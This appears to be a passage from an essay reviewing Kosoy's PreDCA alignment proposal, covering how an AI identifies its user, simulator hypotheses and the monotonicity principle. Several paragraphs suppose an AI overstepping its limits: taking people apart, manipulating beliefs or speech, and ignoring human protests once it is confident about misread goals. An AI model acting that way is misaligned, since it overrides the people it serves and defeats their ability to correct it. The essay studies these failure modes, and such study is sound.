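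Kosoy makes the good point that studying whole programs gives the AI much more information than studying people's past actions. It also avoids the contradiction of supposing that a program returned something different on an input it really received. Even if a person never heard of a new kind of surveillance, there can still be a mathematical fact about what their program would return if given that information. But the AI has to identify the right program, since many programs are consistent with everything the person actually did.

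### Choosing whom to help

The ancient Greeks were also precursors, since they could have acted in ways that prevented anyone from building the AI. An AI that served all its precursors might therefore place some value on glorious deaths in battle. A baby born on another continent the day before the AI's launch probably could not have prevented it, so the baby's interests would count only if some precursor cared about them.

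In the classification step, the AI sorts the precursors by their intelligence and computing resources, perhaps also using a rough model of the human brain. It discards any hypothesis containing a precursor that is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. It also ignores animal precursors, such as a cat.

Kosoy later suggested identifying one user by how closely they interact with the AI. If the AI starts up in a room with the user, it can see the user through a camera, and the user can read everything it writes on a screen. No other agent has such a short causal loop with the AI. The AI could measure the loop by supposing one of them acts at random and calculating how much the other's observations would reveal about those actions.

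In the assistance step, the AI combines the goals of the people it has chosen under each hypothesis, then combines the results across hypotheses. Kosoy also considers choosing a policy by a vote among the hypotheses, weighted by probability. By 2023 she had renamed the scheme "Physicalist Superimitation", and it is now called "Computational Superimitation". *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes it as still informal.

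### What the AI cannot change after launch

Kosoy claims that even taking people apart would not change the goals the AI serves, because their programs were already running before anyone turned it on. She is right if the AI identifies those programs correctly. In that case, the AI gains nothing by converting Bob to conspiracy theories, since it still has to serve Bob as he was before the launch.

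The anchor may also exclude some influence from before the launch. PreDCA uses only the user's life before the AI begins to influence them, and Kosoy defines influence as a relation between computations. If the user saw the results of a test run, the AI's program had already influenced them, so the AI should use their goals from before the test. In the consent example, this would remove the forecast's effect but keep that of the builders' culture, as the logical reading does.

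Holding people's goals fixed does not by itself protect them. Most people strongly object to being taken apart, so an AI that has read their goals correctly will leave them intact. But if the AI has confidently misread those goals, people's protests may not stop it. Kosoy lists this as a weakness because once the AI is sure of its precursors' goals, it defers to people only as far as those goals require.

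Fixing an AI's goals before launch also risks locking in people's present values. Kosoy does not consider this a serious concern, because people who want humanity's values to develop already have that wish in their utility functions. Leake defends QACI similarly. The reply is reasonable for people who have such a wish, but it gives no protection against those who want their present opinions to last forever.

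A more basic limit is that PreDCA identifies a utility function, not the public meaning of a word. A landlord may use "harm" exactly as his neighbours do and agree that an eviction harms the tenant, yet not mind causing it. The AI could learn from his utility function how much he cares about the tenant, but not what "harm" means. Burge's patient raises the same problem, since his own program may contain his mistake about arthritis but not the public meaning of the word.

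The designer could drop value words altogether and have the AI pursue people's goals directly, as Kosoy intends. But some of those goals depend on what people mean by a word. Suppose the user wants the AI never to do anything that people would call harm. If this refers to what people will say at the time, the AI again has a reason to change how they talk. If it refers to what they would have said without the AI's interference, the user's goal includes the original counterfactual, which the AI still has to interpret.

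### Simulators who imitate the world

An AI that prefers simple hypotheses may take seriously the idea that it lives in a simulation run by somebody who wants to influence it. The simulator could have chosen not to run the simulation, which makes them a precursor, so the AI might serve them instead of the user. The classification step should discard such hypotheses, but when Kosoy proposed PreDCA, she said she had no concrete plan for a good enough classifier.

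Kosoy later argued that most of this filtering may be unnecessary. A simulation that fools the AI must include the user, whom the AI observes closely. If the user also reasons as a physicalist, they should consider the simulation as likely as the AI does. She conjectures that two physicalist agents with similar starting beliefs and mostly shared evidence will reach similar conclusions. The AI would then not believe in a simulation that the user had good reason to reject. Nobody has proved this conjecture, and Kosoy notes that a proof might require the two agents to have similar goals, which would be circular because the AI is supposed to get its goals from the user.

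Soto objected that a simulator could alter tiny details of the simulated physics to create a tighter causal loop with the AI than the user has. Kosoy replied that every agent within a certain threshold would count as a user, and that the AI would discard a hypothesis with more than one user or none. Soto then asked whether the simulator could move itself inside the threshold and push the real user out. Kosoy answered that the simulation has to match what the AI sees, including how the AI and the user respond to each other. Small delays might be possible, but not enough to take the user past the threshold.

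Kosoy was more worried about a crude simulation of the user, good enough to fool the AI but too rough to count as an agent. The AI could then identify only the simulator as its user. It might need a looser definition of an agent that includes such rough copies, although Kosoy thinks the mathematics might make this unnecessary.

### Programs the AI could not wish away

The original theory also has trouble with the goal of preventing harm. The bridge transform can never rule out that a program is running, because a closer look at physics might still reveal it. An infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worst case, so if it disliked a program, it would always have to assume that the program was running. Kosoy and Appel therefore require that running more programs never make the outcome worse by the agent's goals, which they call the *monotonicity principle*.

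Suppose one program is a happy life and another is a miserable one. The agent may prefer the happy life alone to the miserable life alone, but not to both lives together. It must also regard the destruction of everything as the worst possible outcome. Kosoy and Appel thought that these restrictions might rarely matter, since an AI would seldom have to choose between total destruction and something even worse. But they are severe for a value word such as "harm", because people often want to prevent suffering without putting anything in its place.

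Ogren's 2025 revision removes the requirement. It calls the original bridge transform "liberal" and introduces a "conservative" one, which starts from the possibilities in which physics contains as little information as possible about what programs return. A program then counts as running only if the description of physics requires it, so an agent can believe that a program is not running and prefer that it not run. Ogren proves that the conservative transform always produces a valid hypothesis about which programs are running, and that applying it again changes nothing.

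Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar solution in 2021, but they expected it to interfere with learning. Under the liberal transform, a more detailed description of physics only narrows down what the agent already believed, but under the conservative transform it can overturn a belief. For example, an AI might conclude that a computer contains no suffering person, then find one when it examines the circuits more closely. Kosoy has since added a note to her 2023 overview that monotonicity now has a "seemingly satisfactory solution".
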